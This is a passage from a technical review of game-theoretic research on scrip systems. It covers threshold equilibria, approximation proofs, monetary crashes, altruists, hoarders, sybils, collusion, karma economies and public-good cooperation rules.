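The theorem also doesn't rule out equilibria without thresholds. Friedman and colleagues point out that these might exist and that some might conceivably be better, though they think this unlikely. Xu and colleagues get a stronger result in their own model, where all robust equilibria with trade are threshold equilibria.

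### Several equilibria at once

In the example, thresholds of 3, 4 and 5 are all fixed points. The search from the top finds 5, the worst of the three, where 25 percent of requests fail because the requester is broke. At a threshold of 3, only 12 percent fail for this reason, because people who save less leave more of the money for others to spend.

Kash and colleagues nevertheless concentrate on the greatest equilibrium, mainly because it is stable. They illustrate this with a hypothetical best-reply function with fixed points at 0, 5 and 10. Repeated best replies lead to 10 if everyone starts above 5, and to 0 if everyone starts below 5. The equilibrium at 5 is the most efficient, but it persists only if everyone starts exactly there.

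The worked example is less clear-cut, because if everyone uses 4, no player has a reason to change. But if a tenth of the players raised their threshold from 4 to 5, λ would fall just enough to make 5 the best reply for all the others. Similarly, if everyone used 3, a tenth of the players moving to 4 would make 4 the best reply for the rest. In the other direction, about nine tenths of the players would have to drop from 5 to 4 before 5 stopped being the best reply. Of the three equilibria, the greatest is therefore much the hardest to dislodge by such one-step changes.

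Another reason to focus on this equilibrium is that people who begin by working at every opportunity and then adjust would end up there. It is also the least efficient equilibrium in which anyone works, so every other equilibrium in which people work provides at least as much welfare.

Much of the multiplicity of equilibria comes from holding the money supply fixed while thresholds vary. Xu and colleagues consider a designer who recommends a threshold K and issues K/2 tokens per player. Earning and spending are then equally likely whatever K is, which removes most of the feedback from other players' thresholds. For any patience and ratio of benefit to cost, they find at least one and at most two values of K for which the recommended threshold is an equilibrium.

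The account of movement towards equilibrium so far assumes that players respond to the long-run consequences of everyone's current strategies. *Mean Field Equilibrium in Dynamic Games with Complementarities* (Adlakha and Johari, 2010) argues that this asks a lot of players in large games in general, and proposes a simpler process. In each period, players look at the current distribution of states, assume it will stay as it is, and play the best strategy for that case. In the games the paper studies, this process leads to the greatest equilibrium if everyone starts in the highest state and to the least if everyone starts in the lowest.

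Their result does not carry over directly to scrip, because it concerns equilibria in which players do more as their own state rises, whereas scrip users work less as their balance grows. Kash and colleagues conjecture that their equilibrium coincides with a mean field equilibrium, in which players respond only to long-run averages. Even if it does, that would not show that simple learning reaches it.

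### From exact to approximate equilibrium

The first existence proof, by Friedman and colleagues in 2006, used a different method. It considered a population of identical players and claimed that an exact Nash equilibrium exists, rather than only an approximate one.

The proof allows players to mix neighbouring thresholds. A threshold of 5.6, for instance, means using 6 with probability 0.6 and 5 with probability 0.4. The best reply, plotted against the threshold that everyone else uses, is a series of steps, and joining the steps with vertical lines produces an unbroken curve. An equilibrium is any point where this curve meets the diagonal, since there the best reply equals everyone else's threshold. If players are patient enough, the curve is on or above the diagonal at the first whole number greater than m. It is on or below the diagonal where the threshold equals all the money in the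 system, so it must meet the diagonal somewhere between these two points.

The following year, Kash and colleagues replaced "best reply" with "ε-best reply". The threshold is the best choice while wealth has its usual distribution, but it might not be when wealth occasionally departs from that distribution, which the 2006 theorem did not account for. They also showed that an equilibrium exists without mixed strategies, as their experiments had always found. This is because the best-reply curve never falls, so it can pass from above the diagonal to below it only along a flat step, where it meets the diagonal at a whole number.

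The example also has mixed equilibria at thresholds of about 3.09 and 4.09, the tipping points between 3 and 4 and between 4 and 5. In each, players must be exactly indifferent between two thresholds, and even a slight change in the cost of working breaks that indifference. Xu and colleagues require an equilibrium to survive small changes in patience and in the ratio of benefit to cost, and they prove that this rules out all mixed equilibria. The threshold of 5 meets this requirement, since it remains an equilibrium at any cost between 0.512γ and 0.594γ.

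Xu and colleagues called many of the proofs in the earlier work "mysterious". The conference papers only sketched several of these proofs, and the 2015 paper supplies the missing steps. Xu and colleagues avoid the approximation by assuming a continuum of players, in which no individual has any weight. The wealth distribution in their steady state never fluctuates, so best replies are exact and no ε is needed. The model of Kash and colleagues has a finite population, so their theorem has to account for fluctuations in the distribution.

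## How many players and how much patience does the result need?

Kash and colleagues show that a threshold chosen for the idealized problem, where the chances of earning and spending are constant, is nearly optimal in the game. They do so by comparing a strategy's payoffs in the two settings. The proof requires a large population to limit one part of the difference and patient players to limit another.

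### Three sources of error

Suppose all the other players use fixed thresholds and one player considers a strategy. The strategy's payoff in the game can differ from its payoff in the idealized problem for three reasons, and the proof limits the difference from each to ε/6.

- Even after wealth has settled near its usual distribution, d*, the chances are only close to their ideal values. The shares at each balance are slightly off, the number of players able to serve varies from round to round, and players can't serve themselves. These discrepancies shrink as N grows.
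- Now and then the distribution strays far from d*. A large N makes this rare.
- Before the distribution has settled, the chances can be quite wrong. Adding players doesn't cure this, but if players are patient enough, the early rounds hardly count.

Each strategy's payoff in the game is therefore within ε/2 of its payoff in the idealized problem, where no strategy does better than the threshold strategy. In the game, the threshold strategy may earn up to ε/2 less than in the idealized problem, and another strategy may earn up to ε/2 more, so switching gains at most ε.

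The second step has a small gap. At most γ + α is at stake in any round, so Kash and colleagues make the probability of an unusual distribution smaller than ε/(6(γ + α)) and multiply it by γ + α. But a round lasts 1/N of a unit of time, and the weights of all rounds in the normalized payoff add up to N, not 1, so the product needs another factor of N. This is easy to repair because the long-run probability of an unusual distribution falls exponentially as N grows, which more than offsets the extra factor.

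The bounds are also conservative, since they include every difference in payoff, whether or not a player could exploit it. The earlier example had two coupons per player, a threshold of 5, δ = 0.95 and α = 0.55γ. The ratio of chances to earn to chances to spend, λ, is 0.84 in that example, but 5 would remain the best threshold at any constant λ between about 0.74 and 0.98. With 1,000 players, random fluctuations typically move λ by only about 0.01, which would give nobody a reason to choose another threshold even if the change were permanent.

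### Why the required patience can depend on N

Let r* be the number of rounds the distribution needs to settle. In the proof, r* depends on N but not on δ, so Kash and colleagues can choose δ last, close enough to 1 that the first r* rounds are negligible. If r* grows quickly with N, larger populations need more patient players.

What matters is r*/N, the settling time in units in which each player makes one request on average. Call it T. A player makes about T requests in that time and does roughly as many jobs at most, so everything that happens before the distribution settles is worth at most about

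(1 − δ) × T × (γ + α)

Suppose γ = 1, α = 0.55, and this error must stay below 0.01. If T is 3, δ = 0.998 is enough for a population of any size. If T equals N, 1 − δ must be below 0.0000065 for 1,000 players and below a thousandth of that for a million.

The number of possible allocations grows exponentially with N, so the settling time could in principle be enormous. Kash and colleagues conjecture, however, that the chain is rapidly mixing, meaning that it approaches its long-run behaviour far sooner than the number of states would suggest, and that r* is proportional to N. If so, T would be a constant, and the required δ would no longer depend on N. They support the conjecture with simulations but don't prove it.

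### How fast wealth settles in simulations

All the simulations use identical players who can always serve, with m = 2 and k = 5. The distance from d* is the sum of the squared differences between the shares, as in the theorem. Kash and colleagues call it the Euclidean distance, but their figures make sense only as squared distances, because with 5,000 players chance alone would produce an unsquared distance of about 0.011, ten times the maximum they report.

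The first simulation starts as close to d* as possible and records the largest distance from d* over a million rounds. The distance never exceeds 0.001 with 5,000 players or 0.0002 with 25,000. These distances correspond to typical errors of about 1.3 and 0.6 percentage points in the share of players at each balance. However, a million rounds is less time for the larger population, because it amounts to only 40 requests per player, compared with 200 for the smaller one.

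The second simulation starts 1,000 players from an extreme distribution in which everyone has either no coupons or five. Averaged over ten runs, the distance falls to 0.008 after two rounds per player and to 0.001 after three. In a third simulation, which varies the population size N, the distance falls below 0.001 after about 3N rounds, as the conjecture predicts.

This makes sense for a low threshold. Each balance has only six possible values and changes more than once per unit of time, so the time it takes to become nearly independent of its starting value should depend on k rather than N. But the experiments cover only one threshold, one amount of money and one type of player. The players in them also keep to their thresholds while wealth is far from d*, and Kash and colleagues acknowledge that convergence might be slower if players noticed the imbalance and found a better strategy.

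### A starting point that takes much longer

Mathematicians have determined the settling time exactly for a closely related system. Merle and Salez (2018), in *Cutoff for the mean-field zero-range process*, study particles that hop between sites, with each occupied site releasing one particle per unit of time on average. If the sites are players and the particles are coupons, this is the scrip chain without a threshold, where everyone is always willing to work. From the worst starting point, the system stays far from its long-run behaviour until about

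N(m + m²/2)

units of time have passed, and then reaches it abruptly. For m = 2 this is 4N. With 1,000 players, each would make about 4,000 requests, for a total of four million rounds.

A simple argument gives the same formula. Suppose one player starts with all the coupons and spends one per unit of time. When the others hold x coupons each on average, a fraction x/(1 + x) of them can pay, so the rich player earns coupons at that rate and loses a net 1/(1 + x) per unit of time. Raising the others' average by a small amount dx takes N dx coupons, which takes N(1 + x) dx units of time. Adding this up from x = 0 to x = m gives N(m + m²/2). *Cutoff for the mean-field zero-range process with bounded monotone rates* (2018) extends the theory to sites that release particles faster when they hold more, up to some maximum rate.

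A threshold keeps players from building up such a hoard, but a player can still start with one. A player who begins with all mN coupons and never works needs about mN units of time to spend them, so the settling time can't be proportional to N rounds for every initial allocation. Kash and colleagues state that their results hold for any initial allocation, which is true as long as δ may depend on N. In their model each coupon initially goes to a random player, which makes large hoards extremely unlikely, and a designer could also give everyone the same number of coupons.

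Players may not be able to profit from a long settling time. While one player holds most of the money, the others have few chances to earn, whatever they do. The proof counts the whole period as a possible gain from deviating because it lacks a finer estimate.

### Thresholds that rise with patience

With the other players' thresholds held fixed, the error bound gives a sufficient N and δ. But the main theorem concerns equilibrium thresholds, which change with δ. In the example, the greatest equilibrium threshold is 5 at δ = 0.95, 23 at 0.99 and about 200 at 0.999. Making the players patient enough for one threshold therefore leads them to use another, for which the bound may require still more patience.

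For any given N, this circularity can be avoided. Nobody can hold more than the mN coupons in the system, so all thresholds above that number amount to the same strategy. That leaves a finite number of cases, and the strictest requirement on δ covers them all. But the theorem also requires a single minimum population size that works for every threshold, and the published proof doesn't establish one. It probably exists, since wealth settles into a predictable distribution even without a threshold, but this has to be proved separately.

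Rapid mixing would not necessarily make the required δ independent of N, for a similar reason. At δ = 0.999, a player with 200 coupons takes about 600 units of time to spend them. The threshold is the point where this delay reduces the value of one more service to roughly the cost of a job, so payoffs at the end of those 600 units still have about 55 percent of their original weight. If δ rises to 0.9999, the threshold and the delay both grow about tenfold and the percentage stays the same. So if some players start at the threshold and the rest with nothing, raising δ never makes the settling period negligible in a sufficiently large population. This problem does not arise if everyone starts with about m coupons.

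### What a small ε allows

ε barely restricts single decisions when players are patient, because one-off gains and losses hardly change their payoffs. Refusing one job gains a player at most (1 − δ)α and loses them at most (1 − δ)(γ − α), since a coupon can't be worth more than the service it buys. At δ = 0.999 and α = 0.55γ, both amounts are below 0.0006γ.

Longer lapses also reduce a player's payoff only slightly. In the example population with a threshold of 5, a player who refused all work for ten units of time would pass up about eight jobs. At δ = 0.999, this would reduce the player's payoff by less than 0.004γ. An ε of 0.01γ therefore barely restricts how people play at the beginning or during any other short period.

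Permanent free riding can't be an ε-best reply as long as ε is well below 0.34γ. Once wealth has settled, a player who follows the threshold of 5 buys 0.753 services per unit of time and does the same number of jobs, for an average payoff of 0.753 × 0.45γ, or about 0.34γ. A player who never works ends up with nothing.

An approximate equilibrium can have a threshold far below a player's exact best reply. In the same population, a player who always volunteered would have a coupon to spend 84 percent of the time instead of 75.3 percent, which would raise their long-run average payoff by only about 0.04γ. For ε = 0.04γ, a common threshold of 5 is therefore acceptable even for extremely patient players, whose exact best reply would be in the hundreds. This helps a designer, because low thresholds leave fewer people without coupons, but it also makes an approximate equilibrium weak evidence about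 how much people will save.

The proof depends on normalizing payoffs by the factor 1 − δ. Friedman and colleagues used the plain discounted sum. On that scale, a normalized gain of 0.01γ at δ = 0.999 is 10γ, equivalent to ten free services. As δ approached 1, the payoffs of the first r* rounds would keep almost their full value and small lasting errors would add up to ever larger totals, so more patience would make the bound worse.

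### Responding to the average

Economists and engineers use the same kind of simplification for many other large games. In a mean field equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best reply to the distribution of states in an infinite population, and the players' strategies produce that distribution. In an oblivious equilibrium, which Weintraub, Benkard and Van Roy developed for competition between firms, each firm responds to its own state and the long-run average state of the market. In both cases, researchers ask how well the strategies perform when the number of players is finite.

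A game played only once gives a best case. Chen, Wu and Xu (2025), in *The equilibrium properties of direct strategy profiles in games with many players*, consider N drivers who choose between two roads. The narrow road's travel time is twice its share of the drivers, and the wide road's travel time equals its share. With infinitely many drivers, a third take the narrow road and both trips take 2/3. If each of N drivers chooses the narrow road with probability 1/3, the expected times are (2N + 4)/(3N) on the narrow road and (2N + 1)/(3N) on the wide one. A driver who switches to always taking the wide road saves 1/(3N) on average, or about 0.003 with 100 drivers. The error is this small because travel times are proportional to the shares, so random fluctuations average out and only the driver's own contribution to congestion remains.

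In games with changing states, fluctuations can carry over from one round to the next. Yang (2015), in *A Link between Sequential Semi-anonymous Nonatomic Games and their Large Finite Counterparts*, still proves that, for any fixed discount factor, the equilibrium of the game with infinitely many players is an ε-equilibrium of the N-player game once N is large enough. The theorem assumes that the other players' states start close to their long-run distribution, so players don't need to be patient enough to outweigh an initial settling period. Yang doesn't estimate the required N, but mentions computations in a related pricing problem where a few dozen players seemed to be enough.

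The set of permitted deviations also matters. Yang compares strategies that depend only on time and a player's own state. Doncel, Gast and Gaujal (2019), in *Discrete Mean Field Games*, prove a similar approximation result for the same kind of strategy, and show that equilibria based on punishing individuals can disappear in the limit of infinitely many players. Kash and colleagues allow deviations that use the entire history and everyone's balance, which makes their guarantee stronger.

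Yardim, Goldman and He (2024), in *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?*, provide explicit error rates. If the population dynamics never widen the gap between two distributions of states, the most a player can gain by deviating is of order

(1 − δ)⁻³ / √N

This bound is for unnormalized payoffs. Multiplying it by 1 − δ gives (1 − δ)⁻²/√N for normalized payoffs. If δ rises from 0.95 to 0.99, the population has to grow by a factor of 625 to keep the normalized bound the same. Greater patience therefore requires more players under this bound, whereas in the scrip proof it makes the early rounds harmless.

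Without that condition on the dynamics, the approximation can be very poor. Yardim and colleagues construct a game in which an infinite population stays evenly split between two states. In a finite population of N players, chance creates an imbalance of order 1/√N as a share of the population, and the dynamics amplify it until everyone is in the same state after order log N steps. In a discounted version of the game, the possible gain from deviating falls no faster than N to the power −log₂(1/δ). A millionfold increase in the population reduces this lower bound by a factor of only 2.8 at δ = 0.95, and 1.2 at δ = 0.99. With a fixed number of rounds, the population must roughly double with each additional round to keep the approximation useful. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) obtains a much milder bound for a game of H rounds, of order H²/√N, by assuming a limit on how much errors can grow.

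A scrip system seems to belong to the well-behaved group, since unusual distributions of wealth fade away in the simulations instead of growing. But the rate of Yardim and colleagues does not carry over directly, because players' states in their model change independently given the current distribution, while in a scrip system one player can gain a coupon only if another loses it.

A few players in very high states could also influence everyone else. *Equilibria of Dynamic Games with Many Players* (2010) rules this out by requiring either a finite number of states or diminishing returns to higher ones, which ensures that extremely high states are rare. Thresholds do the same for scrip by capping balances.

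*Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) describes oblivious equilibrium as a good approximation for industries with many firms, none of them particularly large, but says it may be a poor one where a few leading firms dominate. Kash and colleagues rule out dominant players by building large populations from copies of a small one. If one player in ten is an exceptionally active provider in the small population, one in ten still is among a million players, and each provider's share of the work shrinks toward zero as the population grows. The theorem would not cover a file-sharing network that relied on the same five servers however many users joined.

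## What can stop a scrip system from working?

The Capitol Hill Baby Sitting Co-op, a scrip system of about 150 couples in Washington, D.C., broke down twice, first because it had too few coupons and then because it had too many. Kash and colleagues retell the story in a 2012 companion paper. Each coupon paid for half an hour of babysitting. Many couples wanted to save coupons, so they went out less and looked for more chances to babysit. But a couple could earn coupons only when another couple went out, so hardly anyone managed to save. Requiring members to go out at a certain frequency didn't help, but issuing more coupons did, because couples with a reserve were happy to spend again. The supply then kept growing until most couples felt rich and no longer wanted to give up an evening to earn more, so those who wanted to go out could not find a sitter.

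The scrip model reproduces the second breakdown better than the first. Its players ask for service at a fixed rate and spend whenever they can, so a shortage leaves many of them with no scrip, but nobody forgoes service to save. In *Analyzing Scrip Systems*, Johnson, Simchi-Levi and Sun (2014) study a similar model and suspect that it has no crash from too few coupons because all players value every service equally, whereas real couples care more about some evenings than others.

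### How much money is too much

In a large population, nearly every request from someone with a coupon finds a volunteer. If all players are alike and d₀ is the share who have no coupons, the average normalized payoff is therefore

(1 − d₀)(γ − α)

and a designer should make d₀ as small as possible. Adding coupons does this directly, because more players can pay. It also makes coupons easier to earn, so a reserve lasts longer and the next coupon is worth less. Players respond by lowering their thresholds, which leaves more of the money for others to spend.

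For identical players, adding money therefore never increases d₀ in the greatest equilibrium, as long as people still work. But Kash and colleagues prove that above a critical average amount of money, m*, no threshold greater than zero is an equilibrium. They call this a monetary crash. A crash must eventually happen as money is added, because thresholds do not rise. Once there are more coupons than the thresholds allow people to hold, nobody wants another one.

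In the running example, where δ = 0.95 and α = 0.55γ, the greatest equilibrium changes with m as follows.

| Coupons per player | Threshold | Requests that fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 7 | 49% |
| 1.5 | 6 | 37% |
| 2.0 | 5 | 25% |
| 2.4 | 5 | 18% |
| 2.6 | 4 | 10% |
| 2.7 | 0 | 100% |

The system crashes when the average number of coupons per player, m, reaches about 2.68, and repeated best replies show why the crash is so abrupt. Starting from "always volunteer" with m = 2.6, the thresholds fall to 6, then 5, then 4, and stay at 4. With m = 2.7, coupons are slightly easier to earn, and the best reply to a threshold of 4 is 3. The best reply to 3 is 2, which is less than the average balance, so work stops.

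A system with more patient players can hold more money before it crashes. At δ = 0.99 it crashes at about 5.9 coupons per player, and just before the crash only about 5 percent of requests fail, compared with 9 percent at δ = 0.95. Kash and colleagues calculate that with δ = 0.97 and a cost of only 0.08γ, the crash occurs between 10.25 and 10.5 coupons per player.

If the money supply stays fixed, patience lowers the average payoff because patient players save more, which leaves more players with nothing to spend. With two coupons per player, the average payoff falls from 0.40γ at a threshold of 3 to 0.34γ at 5 and 0.30γ with no limit. Players who save an extra coupon consider the benefit of a larger reserve but not the harm to others of taking that coupon out of circulation.

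The designer's best choice is an m just below m*, but a small misjudgement does the most damage there, so Kash and colleagues suggest leaving a margin. They also note that changing the price has the same effect as changing the money supply. If a service costs two coupons instead of one, everyone's savings buy half as much. When new members join, the designer can start them with no coupons and lower the price so that the average member's savings buy as much as before. Giving newcomers free coupons would tempt existing members to leave and rejoin under another name.

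This kind of crash depends on the price being fixed. Kash and colleagues expect that extra money would cause inflation instead if prices could move freely. But floating prices bring speculation and the trouble of negotiating, so they think a designer might still prefer a fixed price and treat a crash as a sign that the price needs adjusting.

### People who work for nothing, or never stop

Free riders soon run out of coupons, so they are less dangerous here than in anonymous matching games, where habitual defectors can make cooperation break down. But the free riders' initial coupons pass to everyone else. If 4 percent of the players in the example never worked, the average among the rest would rise from 2.6 coupons to 2.71, enough to cause a crash.

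Altruists, who serve anyone without asking for payment, can also discourage others from working. Friedman and colleagues calculate how many it takes to make working pointless for all other players. Let a be the number of altruists and β the probability that any one of them can meet a given request. A player with no coupons still gets service unless every altruist is unable to help, which has probability (1 − β)ᵃ. With γ = 1 and one request a day, money can therefore add at most about

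(1 − β)ᵃ / (1 − δ)

to the player's total payoff, even if it turns every failed request into a successful one. If this is less than α, the cost of a single job, never working is the best strategy whatever anyone else does. (The proof prints this inequality the wrong way round, but the bound on a that follows is correct.)

Suppose that β = 0.01, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.9999 per day. All future requests together then have a weight of 10,000, so the chance of failure must be below 0.1/10,000, or one in 100,000:

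0.99ᵃ < 0.00001, so a > ln(0.00001)/ln(0.99) ≈ 1,145.5

With 1,146 altruists, everyone else stops working, whether the population is ten thousand or ten million, because each altruist can serve any number of people. The bound overestimates the value of money, so fewer altruists would probably be enough.

Ordinary players do well in this case, since they get almost everything free. Friedman and colleagues cite a study of the file-sharing network Gnutella in which almost 70 percent of users shared nothing and the top 1 percent of hosts provided nearly half of the responses. Adding scrip to such a network would not make selfish users contribute unless the designer somehow removed the altruists. The designer has a reason to try, because a network that relies on a few volunteers suffers badly when they leave.

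Smaller numbers of altruists have a mixed effect. Kash and colleagues model them by assuming that a fraction a of all requests is met free of charge, which gives ordinary players an average payoff of

aγ + (1 − a)(1 − d₀)(γ − α)

Altruists' free services raise the average payoff directly, but they also mean that players spend and earn coupons less often. Each coupon then takes longer to use and is worth less today, so thresholds fall, as if the designer had added money. In the example with m = 2, the average payoff rises from 0.34γ without altruists to 0.67γ when they meet 45 percent of requests. At 46 percent, the scrip system crashes and the average payoff falls to 0.46γ, all of it from free services.

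Kash and colleagues noted in 2007 that such a crash can leave ordinary players worse off than they would be without altruists. This happens when the money supply is already close to the limit. With m = 2.6, altruists who met 6 percent of requests would cause a crash, and the average payoff would fall from 0.41γ to 0.06γ. A designer who notices the altruists in time can prevent the crash by withdrawing coupons.

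Hoarders, by contrast, keep working no matter how many coupons they already have, which takes money out of circulation. If a tenth of the players in the example hoard and m = 2, the share of ordinary players with no coupons rises from 25 to 28 percent. But the system cannot crash, because hoarders always accept another coupon. With three coupons per player, the system would collapse if nobody hoarded, but with the hoarders, ordinary players keep a threshold of 5 and 21 percent of them have no coupons.

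Kash and colleagues conclude that welfare keeps rising with m when there are hoarders, so the best money supply would be infinite, though they doubt that anyone would hoard something so plentiful. The conclusion is not quite right even within the model, because the proof relies on coupons becoming easier to earn but does not account for ordinary players keeping smaller reserves when they lower their thresholds. In the example, raising m from 6.6 to 7 lowers ordinary players' threshold from 5 to 4 and increases the share with no coupons from about 18 to 21 percent, because the hoarders take up the extra coupons. With hoarders, this share also never gets as low as the 10 percent that a population without them achieves at m = 2.6.

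### Several identities and shared purses

A sybil is an additional identity that a player creates in order to appear as several people. Even if new identities start without coupons, they are useful because they make the player more likely to be chosen for a job. Suppose that R is a player's ratio of chances to earn to chances to spend, and k is the player's threshold. Kash and colleagues show that in the long run the player can pay for a fraction

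(R − Rᵏ⁺¹) / (1 − Rᵏ⁺¹)

of their requests, or k/(k + 1) if R = 1. In the example with m = 2, R is 0.84 and k is 5, which gives 75 percent. A first sybil doubles R and raises the fraction to 97 percent, and a second raises it to 99 percent. After subtracting the cost of the additional work, the first is worth about 0.10γ in normalized payoff and the second only about 0.01γ. A modest cost of creating identities should therefore keep their number small.

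However, sybils become more attractive as they spread. If everyone else had one, a player without a sybil would have half as many chances to earn as before and could pay for only 42 percent of their requests. Creating one would then be worth 0.15γ. But if everyone had a sybil, players would be no better off than if nobody did, and they would have to maintain their extra identities. Kash and colleagues therefore advise designers to discourage sybils early.

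A few players with many sybils can help the others, because they earn coupons so quickly that they can use low thresholds. They spend most of their time at those thresholds, leaving jobs to everyone else. In one calculation, total welfare rises when a fifth of the players create at least two sybils each, but the remaining players benefit only if that fifth create at least eight each.

Sybils can also cause a crash by making coupons too easy to earn. In the example where the system survives up to at least 10.25 coupons per player without sybils, it crashes at 9.5 if a fifth of the players have one sybil each. Welfare at 9.5 would otherwise be close to its maximum. A designer could make this worse by mistaking the sybils for new members and issuing coupons for them. If the players are identical, a suitable money supply achieves at least as much welfare without sybils, so there is no need to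 take this risk.

Colluding players pool their coupons and act like a single player. They run out less often because their requests rarely all come at once. In the example, two players with a joint threshold of 9 could pay for 81 percent of their requests, compared with 75 percent for two separate players with thresholds of 5 each. The colluding players also leave some work for others, because their joint threshold is less than the separate players' combined total of 10.

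Larger colluding groups meet more of their own requests without using coupons, which leaves fewer paid jobs for outsiders. Kash and colleagues find that outsiders still tend to be better off than they would be without collusion, because the group competes less for the remaining jobs. This result assumes that members volunteer only for jobs they can do themselves. If they can pass jobs to one another, they act as each other's sybils. Collusion can also cause a crash if m is too high. However, the researchers expect groups to stay small, because getting members to contribute is the problem scrip is meant to solve.

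People who collude get much of their benefit from being able to borrow when they run out of coupons, so the paper suggests that a scrip system could offer loans. The designer would then have to make sure people can't escape their debts by returning under a new identity.

### Giving the job to the poorest volunteer

A designer can also change how the system chooses among volunteers. Johnson and colleagues prove that, for a given number of coupons, giving each job to the player with the fewest coupons maximizes welfare if everyone who is asked agrees to serve. If there are at least as many coupons as players, then in the long run at most one player at a time has no coupons, because a player without coupons is first in line for the next job. While another player has none, each coupon spent goes to a player without coupons, so the number of such players doesn't increase if the requester spends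 their last coupon, and it falls if the requester has several. With 1,000 players and an average of one coupon each, at most one request in a thousand fails, compared with 49 percent in the example above.

Scrip is attractive partly because players don't have to monitor or punish each other, and this solution gives that up. In the equilibrium, everyone refuses to serve a player who has wrongly refused a job, so everyone must know who has refused. Without that threat, the rule might weaken the incentive to work. Kash and colleagues warn that favouring poor volunteers could cause a crash, since players who can quickly earn another coupon have less reason to save, but they could not settle the question with their methods. According to Ashlagi, Kerimov and colleagues (2024), in *The Power of Two in Token Systems*, later work by Bo, Dawande and Janakiraman obtains an ε-Nash equilibrium without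 punishments for large populations in which many players can serve each request.

The rule can also limit how many coupons the system can use. A player with few coupons must do one job after another while richer players rest, and might prefer to leave. Johnson and colleagues show that no player will prefer to leave if the benefit of a service is at least N/δ times the burden of providing it, where δ is here the discount factor per round. That is demanding for a group of 150. If the ratio is lower, someone may prefer to quit once the number of coupons exceeds some maximum. In some of their calculations, choosing volunteers at random allows so many more coupons that it produces higher welfare than the rule does.

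Ashlagi and colleagues ask whether the rule still works when players can go into debt and each request has only two randomly chosen candidates. In a large population, let π(i) be the long-run share of players who hold at least i tokens. The provider holds at least i only if both candidates do, which has probability π(i)². For the shares to remain constant, as many players must rise above each balance as fall below it, and this leads to

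π(i + 1) = π(i)²

About 67 percent of players hold zero or more tokens. Squaring that share gives the 44 percent who hold at least one, and squaring again gives 20 percent with at least two and 4 percent with at least three. Taking square roots instead gives the shares at each level of debt. Debts are therefore more spread out than positive balances, but only about 2.5 percent of players owe more than four tokens.

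The intended application is kidney exchange, where hospitals swap donors between patients whose own donors are incompatible. Hospitals often match their easy pairs themselves and submit only the hard ones. In a simulation with data on 1,881 patient–donor pairs from 84 hospitals, most token balances stayed close to zero over 100,000 days. Ten hospitals ended more than 30 tokens from zero, nearly all of them because their pairs were almost exclusively easy or almost exclusively hard to match. The simulation doesn't let hospitals decide which pairs to submit, so it doesn't show that they would cooperate.

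A central planner could also refuse some requests from players who are running low on scrip. *Blind Dynamic Resource Allocation in Closed Networks via Mirror Backpressure* (2019) derives a rule for deciding whether a trade should take place and who should provide the service, and proves that the rule asymptotically maximizes welfare when services differ. It assumes the planner makes these decisions, so it does not address whether players would want to comply.

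### Choosing the threshold and the money together

The designer in the model of Xu and colleagues, who recommends a threshold K and issues K/2 tokens per player, leaves everything else to the players. Each requester meets only one possible provider, so a request can fail because the requester has no tokens or because the provider is already at the threshold. Since all balances from 0 to K are equally common, the share of requests that succeed is

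(K/(K + 1))²

This share is 69 percent for K = 5 and 96 percent for K = 50. More patient players are willing to follow higher thresholds, so the share approaches 100 percent as δ approaches 1. But a supply of K/2 is not always best, because a higher threshold with fewer tokens sometimes does better.

Karma schemes replace the fixed price with bids. In *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* (Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues, 2022), randomly paired players from a large population compete for something only one can have, such as the right of way at a junction. Each bids karma points, and players gain karma by giving way and lose it by going first. They can save karma for occasions when they are in a hurry, which the basic scrip model does not allow for. The paper proves that a stationary Nash equilibrium exists, and its numerical experiments show that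 the allocation can be efficient and fair if players care enough about the future. Nobody has to detect or punish dishonest bids, since bidding high on unimportant occasions leaves less karma for important ones.

*A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (2025) extends the idea to several resources at once, each of which goes to a fixed number of the highest bidders. The system redistributes their payments among the users, which keeps the average amount of karma constant. Karma is divisible in this version, so if payments are proportional to bids, doubling everyone's karma only lets them double their bids. Too much karma would then raise prices, as Kash and colleagues expect for scrip with floating prices, instead of stopping trade.

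## What can patience sustain in a large group that observes every action?

In a passage that Sugaya and Wolitzky quote, David Hume argues that two neighbours can agree to drain a shared meadow, because each knows that the project will fail if he doesn't do his part. He thinks a thousand people cannot, because each will try to leave the work to the others. In a scrip system, people who do this soon have nothing to spend, but a drained meadow benefits everyone, including those who did no digging, so shirkers lose out only if the others respond. If all players see what everyone does and nobody makes mistakes, a thousand players can keep each other working as well as two can. But a simple threshold on the number of contributors achieves this only if it tolerates no defectors.

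### A rule that tolerates no defectors

Suppose N players decide in each round whether to contribute to a public good. Each player's payoff is the fraction of players who contribute, minus c if that player contributes. If everyone contributes, each gets 1 − c, and if nobody does, each gets 0. A contribution returns only 1/N to the person who makes it. When c is between 1/N and 1, all players are better off if everyone contributes than if nobody does, but in any single round each player does better by not contributing.

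Suppose everyone contributes in the first round and then follows a rule T_k, contributing if at least k of the others did so last time. In the strictest useful version, k = N − 1, a player who keeps to the rule gets 1 − c in every round. A player who stops contributing gets 1 − 1/N in that round, since the others still contribute. In the next round all the others stop, and with three or more players they never start again, because each sees that the rest have stopped. From then on the defector can get at most 0, so the normalized payoff from defecting is (1 − δ)(1 − 1/N). The rule is a best reply when

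1 − c ≥ (1 − δ)(1 − 1/N), or δ ≥ 1 − (1 − c)/(1 − 1/N)

With c = 0.4, the critical discount factor is about 0.33 for 10 players, 0.39 for 100 and 0.40 for 1,000. It rises toward c as N grows but never exceeds it, so players with δ = 0.4 can sustain full contribution in a group of any size. A player who defects gains c − 1/N once, which is always less than c, and loses 1 − c in every later round, however many players there are.

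The equilibrium under this rule is not subgame perfect. After a single defection, the defector must contribute under the rule in the next round, because the other N − 1 players all contributed in the last one, but the defector would do better to defect again. Players can fix this by counting their own contributions too and contributing only if all N players did so in the previous round. After any defection, everyone then defects forever, and no one gains by being the only one to contribute.

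### Lower thresholds

Lowering k below N − 1 removes the reason to contribute, because the other players then tolerate a single defector. Suppose ten players all follow T₈ and one of them stops contributing. Each of the other nine still sees eight contributors and carries on, so the defector gains 0.3 in every round. In general, the normalized gain from defecting is c − 1/N for any δ. It rises from 0.3 with ten players to 0.399 with a thousand, whereas in the scrip system a larger population reduces the possible gain from deviating. If everyone follows T_k with k below N − 1, full contribution is therefore not an ε-equilibrium for any small ε.

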